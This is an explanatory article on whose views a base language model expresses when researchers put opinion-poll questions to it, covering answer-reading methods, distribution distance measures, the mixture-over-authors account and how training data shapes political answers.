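# Whose view a base language model expresses when it answers a survey question

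## What is a base model, and how is it surveyed?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. A base model is a large language model that its developers have trained on an enormous body of text by many authors but have not yet trained to act as an assistant. Researchers put opinion-poll questions to base models and compare the answers with those of human populations. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced the usual method, turning polls by the Pew Research Center, an American survey organisation, into a test called OpinionQA. The method is easy to run, but its results are hard to interpret because a base model has no obvious identity to which the opinions could belong.

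### Predicting the next token

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A model's context is the text it has received so far. For any context, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities add up to one. After "The capital of France is", nearly all the probability should fall on "Paris", with a little on "a" or "located". To produce a longer text, a program picks a token at random in proportion to these probabilities, adds it to the context and runs the model again.

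The probabilities come from pretraining. Developers run documents through the model and, at each position, adjust its parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) so that it gives slightly more probability to the token that came next in the document. The procedure is the same for a novel, a forum quarrel and a page of code. Šekrst (2026) points out in *Who Put the I in AI?* that the procedure involves no notion of a question, an answer or a user.

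Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that predicting some stories well requires a model to represent what each character wants and believes. Their example is a short story completed by the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's assistant. In the story, Linda wants a reference from her ex-colleague David, who has secretly been seeking the same job and sends a lukewarm one.

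The Olmo 3 models, which the Allen Institute for AI released together with all their training data, show how much text is used to train a base model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by 100 billion tokens of selected material in a stage called midtraining, and then 50 or 100 billion tokens to adapt the model to long documents. The model is still a base model after all three stages.

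### Continuing and replying

Post-training turns the predictor into an assistant. Developers usually begin with more next-token training on a small, curated set of dialogues in which an assistant answers well. Šekrst gives the example of 0.6 billion tokens of dialogue against 4 trillion in pretraining, or about one dialogue token for every 6,700 pretraining tokens. Developers then collect judgements about which of two answers is better and adjust the model towards the preferred kind. The result is a post-trained model, and the character whose replies it produces by default is its assistant persona.

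GPT-3, an early base model, and InstructGPT, its post-trained successor, show the difference. According to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), GPT-3 was trained to predict the next word of internet text, not to do what a user asks. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, compared how the two models responded when asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old. GPT-3 might go on to the theories of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it was guessing at the pattern of some random web page. InstructGPT replied that people went to the Moon and took pictures.

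To a base model, a request is the opening of a document, and a reply is only one possible continuation. Another question is also quite likely, since questions often come in lists. To get an answer, one has to write an opening that an answer would naturally follow. When Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, wanted two base models to describe themselves, they wrote the beginning of a self-description and had the models finish it. The same method can make a base model act as a rudimentary assistant without any post-training, though it is still predicting text. Marks and colleagues explain that if a developer formats the context as a dialogue with a helpful assistant, the most probable continuation is a helpful reply.

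The distinction between base and post-trained models has blurred over time. Ettinger and colleagues put instruction data and worked reasoning into midtraining to prepare the model for post-training. Šekrst contrasts the Pile, a training corpus assembled before assistant transcripts became widely available, with the OLMo 2 corpus, which contains them. The training text of a recent base model therefore includes many assistant transcripts, which were almost absent from that of a 2020 model. Developers do not release the base versions of their strongest models, as Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) note in *Emulate or Estimate?*, so published surveys of base models cover older systems and openly available ones.

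### One question, two readings

One of the Pew questions in OpinionQA is about how much confidence people have in the military to act in the public's interest. The options are "a great deal", "a fair amount", "not too much" and "none at all", and respondents may also refuse to answer. Suppose 35% of the public choose the first option, 45% the second, 15% the third and 5% the fourth. (These figures, and the model's figures below, are invented.) There are two common ways to get a comparable answer from a model.

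The token-probability reading treats the question like an item in a multiple-choice test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, describe the standard template: the word "Question" and the question itself, then the options on lines that begin with A, B, C and D, then the word "Answer" and a colon. The researcher looks up the probability that the model gives to each letter as the next token. Say these are 0.18, 0.12, 0.06 and 0.04. They add up to 0.40, and the other 0.60 lies on tokens that are no use here, such as a line break or the first word of a sentence. The researcher ignores those and divides each letter's probability by the total for all four:

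$$M(i) = \frac{p_i}{p_A + p_B + p_C + p_D}$$

This gives 0.45, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10. The calculation takes one run of the model and no sampling. Santurkar and colleagues leave out the refusal option, because it has no place in the order from much confidence to none, and measure it separately. They found that the letters held at least 30% of the probability on average before the division, which they consider enough for the result to be more than noise. For some models, though, the procedure may discard more probability than it keeps.

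In the free-text reading, the model doesn't see the survey's options. Grief-Albert and colleagues wrote the opening of an interview transcript, ending with the interviewer's question and the label for the participant's turn, and had each base model continue it 100 times per question. Another language model then assigned each continuation to one of the survey's options or marked it as unusable. In the military example, a continuation such as "mostly, yes, though I have my doubts about the generals" would presumably be assigned to "a fair amount". Suppose 80 of the 100 continuations are usable, and 20, 36, 16 and 8 of them are assigned to the four options. Dividing by 80 gives the options shares of 0.25, 0.45, 0.20 and 0.10.

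Each way of reading the answer has its own source of error. With letter answers, a model may favour a letter or position regardless of what the option says, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found a bias towards "A". Grief-Albert and colleagues chose free text partly to avoid this and partly because a bare letter leaves no text to inspect. But free text makes the result depend on the judge. On a sample of 200 continuations, their judge agreed with a human annotator 74% of the time, a Cohen's kappa of 0.66 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is full agreement). Depending on the base model, 79% to 87% of continuations were usable, and the rest were dropped.

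The method used to read a model's answer can affect how consistent that answer appears. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods over 32 million simulated answers. One of its tests reversed the order of the options and replaced lettered options with full text. In the largest models, agreement across these versions (again on a kappa scale) was 0.27 for first-token probabilities and 0.76 for free text that was classified afterwards. In the smallest models, it was 0.34 for first-token probabilities and 0.20 for free text. All of these models were post-trained, so the figures do not carry over directly to base models, but they are a good reason to treat the reading method as part of what a survey of a model measures.

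The two readings also place the model in different documents, since a lettered list followed by "Answer" looks like an exam rather than an interview. When the context contains only the question and its format, the result is the model's default answer for that format.

### A distribution without respondents

Both readings produce an answer distribution, which gives a probability for each option. In a knowledge test only the most likely option would count, but a survey needs the whole distribution, because a population in which 51% have confidence in the military is very different from one in which 99% do.

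A poll of people yields a distribution too, although no single respondent supplies one. Each person picks one option, which amounts to a distribution with everything on that option. The pollster then averages:

$$H(i) = \sum_h w_h F_h(i)$$

Here $F_h(i)$ is 1 if person $h$ chose option $i$ and 0 otherwise. The weights $w_h$ add up to one, and pollsters set them to correct for groups that are over- or underrepresented in the sample. The 35% for "a great deal" exists only in the sum, and the polling organisation could in principle list the people behind it. Nobody can draw up such a list for the model's 0.45, which came from a single calculation by a single network. The survey's distribution and the model's look alike, which raises the question of whose distribution the model's is. One proposal is that it is also an average, over the authors who might be writing the text. It could also be closer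 to the indecision of one speaker, or a by-product of the letters on the page.

### Measuring the distance between two distributions

To compare a model with a reference population (the group of people whose answers serve as the yardstick), researchers need a number for how far apart two distributions are. Total variation distance is the simplest. It adds up the differences option by option and halves the sum:

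$$TV(H,M) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |H(i) - M(i)|$$

For the token-probability reading above, the differences from the public's distribution are 0.10, 0.15, 0 and 0.05, so the distance is 0.15. The distance can range from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no option in common.

Total variation does not depend on the order of the options. Santurkar and colleagues give an extreme example in which every person answers "a great deal", one model puts all its probability on "a fair amount", and another puts all of it on "none at all". Both models have a total variation distance of 1, although "none at all" is much further from "a great deal".

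The 1-Wasserstein distance repairs this. It treats each distribution as a pile of earth over the positions 1 to 4 and measures the least work that would reshape one pile into the other, where work is the amount moved times the number of steps. In the extreme case the model that answers "a fair amount" is at distance 1 and its rival at distance 3. With $N$ ordered options, the calculation compares running totals:

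$$WD(H,M) = \sum_{i=1}^{N-1}\left|\sum_{j=1}^{i}\big(H(j) - M(j)\big)\right|$$

The running totals are 0.35, 0.80 and 0.95 for the public, and 0.45, 0.75 and 0.90 for the token-probability reading. The gaps are 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05, which add up to a distance of 0.20.

The largest possible distance is $N-1$, so Santurkar and colleagues convert each distance into an alignment score of $1 - WD/(N-1)$ and average the scores over questions. "Alignment" here means only closeness to a chosen group's answers, and a score of 1 is a perfect match. In the extreme case, the two models score 0.67 and 0.

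Normalised entropy describes one distribution on its own and needs no reference population. It measures how evenly the probability spreads over the options, relative to the most even spread possible:

$$\frac{-\sum_i M(i)\log M(i)}{\log N}$$

Entropy is 0 when one option has all the probability and 1 for the uniform baseline, which gives every option the same probability. It doesn't depend on the order or content of the options, so a public that splits evenly between the first two options has the same entropy, 0.5, as one that splits evenly between the two extremes.

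| | A | B | C | D | Total variation | Wasserstein | Alignment score | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.84 |
| Token-probability reading | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Free-text reading | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Uniform baseline | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1 |

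In this example, free text is closer to the public on total variation but farther away on Wasserstein distance, so the choice of measure decides which reading looks closer. The uniform baseline in the last row contains no information about anyone's opinion, yet it still scores 0.80. Results from real surveys are similar. On 59 four-option Pew questions about economic matters, Grief-Albert and colleagues found an average Wasserstein distance of 0.547 between the uniform baseline and the general public, which converts to an alignment score of about 0.82. A model that scores 0.8 may therefore match the public no better than one that spreads its answers evenly.

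These measures can rank populations by how closely their answers resemble a model's. But resemblance alone does not establish whose view a base model expresses when it answers a survey, or whether it has any view of its own.

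## Why would a base model's answer be a mixture over authors?

Pretraining documents come from a great many authors, and few carry a reliable label of who wrote them. Predicting how such a document continues therefore involves two unknowns: who is writing, and what that author would write next. The mixture account holds that a base model's answer averages over the first unknown:

$$p(y \mid c) = \sum_a p(a \mid c)\, p(y \mid a, c)$$

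Here $c$ is the context and $y$ is an answer. The author weight $p(a \mid c)$ is the probability that author $a$ is writing, given the context, and $p(y \mid a, c)$ is the probability that this author would answer $y$ at this point. An author can be a person, a character in a story or any other process that produces text, such as a program that fills in forms. The formula is the pollster's average with possible authors in place of respondents. Unlike the pollster's weights, the author weights can change with every sentence of context.

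### Two authors and one question

Suppose that everyone who writes about the minimum wage belongs to one of two types. When the question is whether it should rise, authors of type L say yes with probability 0.9 and authors of type R with probability 0.2. The context so far gives L a weight of 0.4 and R a weight of 0.6. The probability of a yes is then

$$0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.48$$

Now add a sentence to the context, say a remark about last night's union meeting, that L authors are four times as likely to write as R authors. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, multiplies each weight by the probability that its author would have written the sentence, and then rescales the weights so that they add up to one:

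$$p(L \mid c') = \frac{0.4 \times 4}{0.4 \times 4 + 0.6 \times 1} = 0.727$$

The probability of yes is now 0.727 × 0.9 + 0.273 × 0.2 = 0.709. It has risen by 23 percentage points, although no author has changed opinion. L authors still say yes nine times in ten, and R authors two times in ten.

Context can also change the second factor, how likely each type of author is to say yes. If the added text were an essay in favour of a higher minimum wage, it might persuade authors of both types. If L's probability of a yes rose to 0.95 and R's to 0.55, with the weights unchanged, the overall probability would be 0.71. A researcher who sees only the shift from 0.48 to 0.71 can't tell whether the context made different authors more likely or persuaded the same ones.

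### Why good prediction needs a guess at the author

Pretraining penalizes a model on each token in a document by the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each continuation actually follows text of this kind. If each document has one author from some population, those frequencies equal the sum above, by elementary probability theory. A model that minimizes the average penalty on text from many authors must therefore give answers that are a mixture over those authors, whatever computation it uses.

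A predictor that ignores the author does worse when a document contains more than one opinion. Suppose the author answers the minimum-wage question and then a second question on which the two types divide in the same way, and that within each type the two answers are independent. A yes to the first question raises L's weight to 0.75, so the second answer is yes with probability 0.725. After a no, that probability is 0.254. A model that predicted 0.48 in both cases would have an average log penalty of 0.999 bits on the second answer, while a model that revised the weights would average 0.832 bits, a sixth less. Training tends to remove errors of that size if the network has the capacity.

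Other work also assumes a hidden variable behind each document. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) treats a document as generated by first drawing a latent context and then drawing the tokens given that context. The mathematics works equally well if the hidden variable is a topic or a genre rather than an author, so treating it as an author with opinions requires an account of how people come to write what they write.

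### Beliefs, desires and an inconsistent encyclopedia

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, offers such an account. It borrows from philosophy the idea that agents act on beliefs about the world and desires about how it should be. A text then comes about in three steps. A population supplies an agent with beliefs $B$ and desires $D$, the agent forms an intention $I$ to communicate something that fits them, and the agent puts the intention into words as an utterance $U$:

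$$(B, D) \sim p_{\text{agent}}, \qquad I \sim p_{\text{intention}}(\cdot \mid B, D), \qquad U \sim p_{\text{utterance}}(\cdot \mid I)$$

A corpus records only utterances, and a language model is a smoothed version of their overall distribution. But predicting the end of an utterance from its beginning requires some information about what led the writer to produce it. Andreas gives the example of a text that begins by announcing the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. Hardly anyone believes this, so general facts about rutabagas are little help in predicting the next sentence, which depends on what else a person with that belief would believe.

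A human author has beliefs before writing the first word, but a model starts generating text with no commitment to any set of beliefs. Each token it samples then narrows down who the author could be.

Andreas tested the idea in an invented world with three types of author. Type A authors believe one set of propositions, type B authors believe another, and type O authors believe everything in both sets, even where the two contradict each other. Each type writes a third of the articles in an encyclopedia, and each article has a single author. Andreas generated 10,000 articles, each with ten propositions and no byline, and trained a small LSTM (an older kind of network than the one behind today's large models) to predict them.

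Although the encyclopedia as a whole contradicts itself, most of the articles the network generated fit a single belief set. Of all the generated articles, 31% were consistent with an A author, 33% with a B author and 36% only with an O author. If the network had learned only the overall frequency of each proposition, nearly all its articles would have combined A and B beliefs and so counted as type O. Each type of author wrote a third of the corpus, and the network, given no context, generated each type of article about as often as that type appeared in its training text.

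Andreas then trained a linear classifier on the network's internal state at the fifth token of an article, and it identified the author type of new articles with 98% accuracy. A classifier can find information that has no influence on a network's output, so Andreas also set the network's starting state to the average state for A articles. The network then produced A-type text 89% of the time and O-type text the rest of the time. The network could write as any of the three types, which is why Andreas declines to ascribe beliefs to it as a whole.

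Product reviews are a less artificial case than lists of propositions written by three kinds of author, since reviewers disagree with each other but each review tends to have one attitude. In a 2017 experiment that Andreas describes, Radford and colleagues trained an LSTM on the text of 82 million Amazon reviews, without the star ratings. A single unit in the network tracked whether the reviewer liked the product, and it predicted whether ratings were positive or negative with 92% accuracy. Fixing that unit at a high or low value made the generated reviews favourable or hostile.

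Another experiment that Andreas reviews, by Lin and colleagues, varied only the context. They asked language models questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. With a standard context, about 38% of the answers were truthful. This rose to 58% when the context attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith, and fell below 20% when the context contained conspiracy theories and pseudoscience. None of these contexts contained information about the questions. This is what we would expect from the formula if the context shifts weight between well-informed and misinformed authors. Even with Professor Smith, 42% of the answers were wrong, so either the context left much weight on other authors or the model didn't know the correct answers.

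### One undecided author or two decided ones

The 0.48 in the minimum-wage example came from two types of author with fairly firm views. The formula would give the same answer distribution for a single author, with a weight of 1, who is torn and says yes 48% of the time. A researcher can't tell the two cases apart from a single distribution, however precisely they measure it.

A second question in the same context can distinguish a mixture over authors from a single undecided author. If the two types say yes to it with the same probabilities as on the first question, 0.9 and 0.2, the mixture gives two yeses with probability 0.4 × 0.9² + 0.6 × 0.2² = 0.348. The undecided author answers each question independently, with a 0.48 chance of yes, so the probability of two yeses is 0.48² = 0.230.

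| | Yes, yes | Yes, no | No, yes | No, no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L and R mixture | 0.348 | 0.132 | 0.132 | 0.388 |
| One undecided author | 0.230 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.270 |

Each row gives yes a probability of 0.48 on either question alone, but the rows differ in how the two answers are correlated. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) makes the more general point that we can learn the spread of possibilities behind a model's predictions from sequences of them, but not from a prediction for one step.

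A model that tends to repeat its previous answer would also produce too many double yeses, even if it were not mixing over authors. One remedy is to reverse the wording of the second question, so that L authors say no to it with probability 0.9 and R authors with probability 0.2. The mixture then predicts two yeses with probability 0.132, while the undecided author would give two yeses with probability 0.250, and a tendency to repeat answers would raise that probability further.

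A good predictor has to distinguish the two cases even while they give the same next answer, because they lead to different predictions later in a document. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) found that small networks do something like this. They trained transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, on sequences of symbols from artificial sources with a handful of hidden states. For every sequence, they calculated the probabilities an ideal observer would give to the hidden states. A linear map could recover those probabilities from the network's internal activity.

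One of their sources emits two random bits and then a third that depends on whether the first two differ. Many different states of knowledge about this source lead an observer to the same prediction for the next bit. Distances between the network's internal states closely matched distances between the ideal observer's states of knowledge ($R^2$ = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), but matched differences in the next-bit prediction much less well ($R^2$ = 0.31). So training only to predict the next symbol can produce a network that distinguishes situations with identical next-symbol predictions. This result doesn't settle whether a large base model does the same for political opinions, since nobody can calculate the ideal observer's probabilities for the internet.

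### A simulator and its characters

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, reach a similar view by thinking about conversation. They adopt the pseudonymous writer janus's distinction between a simulator and its simulacra. The simulator is the base model together with the procedure that samples text from it. A simulacrum is a character that appears in the text, and it exists only while the simulator is running. A character can appear to have beliefs and goals, but the simulator has none of its own. The distinction helps avoid a common mistake in reading surveys, attributing one character's answer to the network.

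At any point in a text, many characters may fit what has come so far. Shanahan and colleagues call this a superposition of characters, meaning a probability distribution over them. Each new sentence rules some out and makes others more likely.

Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions, in which a person asks a dialogue program to think of an object and then tries to guess it by asking yes-or-no questions. A human player would choose an object at the start. Unless the program has kept a hidden note, it has not chosen one and only produces answers that fit its earlier ones. They say that if the person gives up, asks for the object and then has the program generate that last reply again, it will sometimes name a different object that also fits every earlier answer, which would not happen if it had settled on one object at the start.

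Surveys can involve the same kind of regeneration. When Grief-Albert and colleagues drew 100 continuations of a single interview opening, nothing required the 100 interviewees to be the same person. But different answers alone do not show that the interviewees have different settled opinions, because one wavering interviewee could also give different answers. The game is informative because its answers stay consistent with earlier ones. A similar test for interviews would continue each one over several questions and check whether the opinions within it are consistent, which is a longer version of the two-question test.

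Shanahan and colleagues use superposition to describe behaviour, without claiming that the network explicitly represents these characters. They conclude that a base model has no "true authentic voice" behind its roles. Andreas makes the stronger claim that the network sometimes represents features of the author and uses them. The survey argument needs only the weaker claim, because the mixture formula describes the model's output probabilities. Both works are mainly about text prediction, though Marks and colleagues extend the idea to the assistant persona.

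### Context as evidence

If a base model's answer is a mixture over authors, the weights on different authors should change with context roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes. The best place to look for this is in-context learning, where a language model picks up a task from examples in its context without changing its parameters. For example, after "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3 completes "Marie Curie was" with "Polish".

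Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that the model infers what kind of document it is continuing. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey of the field, credits them as the first to interpret the ability in this way. Their central equation is the mixture formula with hidden "concepts" in place of authors:

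$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \int p(\text{output} \mid \text{concept}, \text{prompt})\; p(\text{concept} \mid \text{prompt})\; d(\text{concept})$$

A concept here is whatever stays constant through a document and governs what comes next. In a short biography, for instance, a name tends to be followed by a nationality and then an occupation. Xie and colleagues assume that the model has learned its training distribution exactly and that the concept behind the examples is among those behind the training text. Under these assumptions, they prove that as the number of examples grows, the weight of every other concept shrinks to zero relative to the right one, and the most probable output becomes the correct one.

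The theorem also requires every example in a list to carry more information about the concept than the jumps between examples obscure. These jumps introduce some error into the inference because they are unusual in ordinary documents. Biographies, for instance, do not normally jump from one person's nationality to the next person's name. A bare survey question with lettered options is also an unusual document, and it may contain very little that distinguishes one author from another. In that case, the weights on different authors should stay close to whatever they are for documents that look like questionnaires.

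Xie and colleagues also trained small networks on about 10 million tokens of artificial text generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, in line with the theory. When all the training documents came from a single concept, extra examples made no difference. Learning also failed when the examples followed concepts that had not appeared in training. Applied to surveys, this would mean that a context can elicit only the kinds of author that the training text contains. That limit may be too strict for a large base model, which is trained on enough text to combine familiar traits into a kind of author absent from that text, but an experiment with five concepts cannot show how well it does so.

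Experiments on full-sized language models give the same idea some support. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) used survey-like yes-or-no questions that asked whether the model would say a given statement. The context contained up to 128 earlier questions, with the answers of a particular character, such as one who believes that life has no meaning. The first few examples had little effect on the model's next answer. As more were added, the answers switched to the character's over a fairly short range, then levelled off. A formula that multiplies prior odds by the weight of evidence reproduced the answers with a correlation of 0.98 on data left out of the fitting.

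This is good evidence that context shifts weight between possible speakers, but the updating was slower than Bayes' rule predicts. In the L and R example, every yes multiplies the odds of L by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, so the tenth yes has as much effect as the first, whereas in the fitted formula later examples have less effect. Bigelow and colleagues also tested only post-trained models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, which already had a strong tendency to answer as an assistant. A base model starts with different weights on the possible speakers and might revise them at a different rate.

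### How far real models depart from the ideal

Falck and colleagues put the Bayesian reading to a stricter test, and it failed. They used a property that every mixture has when the order of the answers carries no information. In the minimum-wage example, the second answer is yes with probability 0.725 after a yes and 0.254 after a no. Averaging over the two possible first answers gives

$$0.48 \times 0.725 + 0.52 \times 0.254 = 0.48$$

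which is the probability of a yes on the first question. Statisticians call this the martingale property. If a model lacks it, the model's forecast drifts merely because the model has generated more text, even though no new information has come in. No fixed set of authors with fixed opinions could behave like that.

Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral and several generations of GPT, and conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. In their simplest experiment, the context listed 50 results of a biased coin and the model continued the list. Most of the models stayed within the range a Bayesian predictor would produce over the next 25 results, but departures were more frequent over the next 100. When the lists contained draws from a normal distribution, all but one of the models clearly departed from the Bayesian range.

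This verdict is less damaging for a survey of a base model than it sounds. The largest GPT-3 did better on the coin lists than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Falck and colleagues suggest that this may be because the later models were trained to follow instructions. The failures also grew with the length of the generated sequence, and reading the token probabilities for one survey question involves no generation. They are a bigger concern for a researcher who has a model write out 100 respondents in the same context than for one who starts a new context for each respondent. A list of coin flips is also a poor substitute for a document with an author. The results still show that the mixture formula does not hold exactly.

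Failures are easier to see in ordinary text. Andreas quotes output from a 2022 model in which the narrator never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, then says she always made it for them as a child. A person with coherent memories would not write that, so the model had failed to keep its author consistent for even two sentences. Andreas lists several possible causes, including that training never labels an author's hidden features and that a person's full set of beliefs is too large to fit into a short context. He thinks the evidence shows that models represent narrow parts of an author's state in English text, but does not show a general model of beliefs and desires.

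### Which authors?

Even a perfect mixture would leave open who its authors are. Instead of L and R authors, the mixture for the first question could give 48% of the weight to people who always say yes and 52% to people who always say no. Any distribution of answers to a single question can be described this way, so the formula rules nothing out. It becomes a testable hypothesis only when the same authors have to account for the answers to several questions and for how those answers change with the context.

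Asking more questions rules out some mixtures but can still leave more than one that fits. Suppose two other types of author, with equal weights of 0.5, say yes with probability 0.823 and 0.137. Their mixture gives the same probability of a yes as before, 0.48, and the same probability of two yeses, 0.348. A third question of the same kind only just separates the two populations, since the probability of three yeses is 0.296 for L and R and 0.280 for the others. A theorem by the statistician Bruno de Finetti, which Falck and colleagues use, shows that under mild conditions any predictor whose probabilities don't depend on the order of the answers can be described as a mixture. But the theorem guarantees only components with different answer rates. A researcher who calls them conservatives and liberals, young and old, or two moods of one person is adding an interpretation.

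Some components may not correspond to anyone with an opinion. Andreas acknowledges that real training text includes writing with no particular communicative purpose and the output of automated processes. Many people edit an encyclopedia article. A novelist gives a character views that the novelist rejects, and a press officer writes what the employer wants to hear. The formula covers all of these cases because it counts any process that produces text as an author. But $p(y \mid a, c)$ is then the probability that the process would write $y$, and what it writes may differ from what anybody believes.

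This matters most for a bare question that doesn't identify a speaker. Suppose the layout of the minimum-wage question puts half the weight on practice tests, where yes is the marked answer half the time, and leaves the other half on L and R authors in their old proportions. The probability of a yes is then 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.48 = 0.49. This is close to the earlier 0.48, but half the weight is now on documents that don't express anyone's view of the minimum wage.

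## Whose writing supplies the authors?

When the context says little about who is writing, a base model's author weights should stay close to the frequencies in its training text. Those frequencies count text rather than people, because the training penalty is an average over tokens. For a group of people $g$, the starting weight is roughly

$$p(g) \propto N_g \, t_g \, k_g$$

where $N_g$ is the number of people in the group, $t_g$ is the average number of tokens each of them has put online, and $k_g$ is the share of that text that the developer's filters keep. People who never publish anything have no weight at all. A poll, by contrast, tries to weight groups by $N_g$ alone.

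In the minimum-wage example, L authors say yes with probability 0.9 and R authors with probability 0.2. If the public divides evenly between the two groups, a poll would find 55% in favour. Suppose L authors write three times as much as R authors, and the filters keep 40% of L's text and 60% of R's. L's weight is then 0.6/(0.6 + 0.3), or two thirds, and the model's probability of a yes is 0.67. The formula is only rough, because the weights depend mainly on text that resembles the context. For example, a novelist's million words add little weight when the context looks like a forum thread.

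### Counting text instead of people

A party's share of tweets can differ from its share of Twitter users. For *CommunityLM*, Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022) collected tweets from 2019 and early 2020 by Americans, whom they classed as Democrats or Republicans based on which politicians each user followed. They set the cut-offs to match an existing estimate of the party balance on Twitter, which gave them 182,788 Democrats and 72,186 Republicans, or 2.5 to one. After they removed very short tweets, Democrats had only 1.6 times as many tweets as Republicans, because the average Republican had contributed 66 tweets and the average Democrat 41. A model trained on all these tweets would give Democrats less weight than their share of these users, but more than their share of American voters.

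Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) give the best figures on the political balance of whole pretraining corpora in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* They randomly sampled English documents, leaving out code and mathematics, and had two language models label each one as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

| Corpus | Base model trained on it | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-to-right ratio |
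|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3 7B (main pretraining) | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3 7B (midtraining) | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2 11B | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia 12B | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |

At least 93% of the documents in each corpus were neutral, mostly because they had nothing to do with politics. Left-leaning documents were about twice as common as right-leaning ones. The true imbalance may be larger, because on a test set of news articles the labelling method found 75% of the right-leaning pieces and only 59% of the left-leaning ones.

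Dolmino 3, a smaller and more heavily filtered collection than Dolma 3, has a lower share of political documents (4.9% against 6.0%) but nearly the same balance between left and right. Comparing these two collections suggests that filtering for quality reduced the share of political writing without favoring either side much. But a left-right count can miss other losses. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), an audit of what developers disclose about pretraining, cites earlier studies which found that filters exclude a disproportionate amount of text associated with minority identities.

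The mix of authors also changes with the language of the question. The dataset behind *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) contains 118 million articles from state media in 114 languages. In several languages with little text online, state media supply a substantial share of all web data, up to 17.8% for Uyghur. A base model answering a survey question in Uyghur may therefore give considerable weight to writers who work for a government. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that commercial models gave more positive answers about China's institutions and leaders when asked the same questions in Chinese rather than English. Those models are post-trained, but the difference is what one would expect if the authors differ by language.

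Two studies have checked whether models' opinions resemble those in their training text. Ceron and colleagues asked models to agree or disagree with 239 statements from European voting-advice questionnaires, using 72 versions of each statement and collecting 30 answers per version. Across eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare, the models' stances correlated strongly with those in the training documents (r = 0.88), and for most models this was already true before post-training. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) compared models' leanings on 32 US Supreme Court cases with their training corpora and with surveyed public opinion. The leanings followed the corpora and had no strong correlation with public opinion.

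The formula predicts this pattern, but a correlation over eight issues is weak evidence. Ceron and colleagues also found that the corpora express very similar stances, so each model would probably match another model's corpus about as well as its own. Researchers have to change the text to learn whether it causes the answers.

### Changing the text and asking again

The first experiments of this kind used small models that are now several generations old. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued pretraining copies of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words, each on one of six text collections of similar size. The collections held left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning text from either news sites or Reddit. They then gave each model the 62 statements of the Political Compass, an online test that places people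 on an economic and a social axis, each running from −10 to 10.

Left-leaning text generally moved the models to the left and right-leaning text to the right. The largest shift was RoBERTa's, from 2.97 to −3.03 on the social axis after training on left-leaning Reddit posts. Most shifts were much smaller. On average, Reddit text moved RoBERTa by 1.60 points on the social axis and news text by 0.64. Training for longer or on more partisan text did not push the model to the extremes.

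Feng and colleagues suspect that the added text was too small a part of the models' total training data. Under the mixture account, another possible reason is that new Reddit posts mainly change the author weights for contexts that look like Reddit, and a request to respond to a formal statement looks rather different.

Jiang and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-2 on 4.76 million Democratic tweets and another on the same number of Republican tweets. To keep the question close to the training text, they had each copy finish 1,000 tweets that began with, for example, "Joe Biden is the", and scored how favourable the results were. They compared these scores with a 2020 survey in which supporters of both parties rated 30 people and groups. The difference between the two copies correctly predicted which party's supporters had given the higher rating 97% of the time.

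This is less impressive than it sounds, because a simple search for tweets containing the surname or group name, scored in the same way, was also right for 28 of the 30. About two thirds of the generated tweets were word-for-word copies of training tweets, so drawing an answer from a network this small often meant drawing a tweet from the crowd. Views also varied within each crowd. After "Dr. Fauci is a", the Republican copy's most likely words were "liar" (3.0%) and "joke" (2.7%), but "hero" came third at 2.1%, compared with 10.4% in the Democratic copy.

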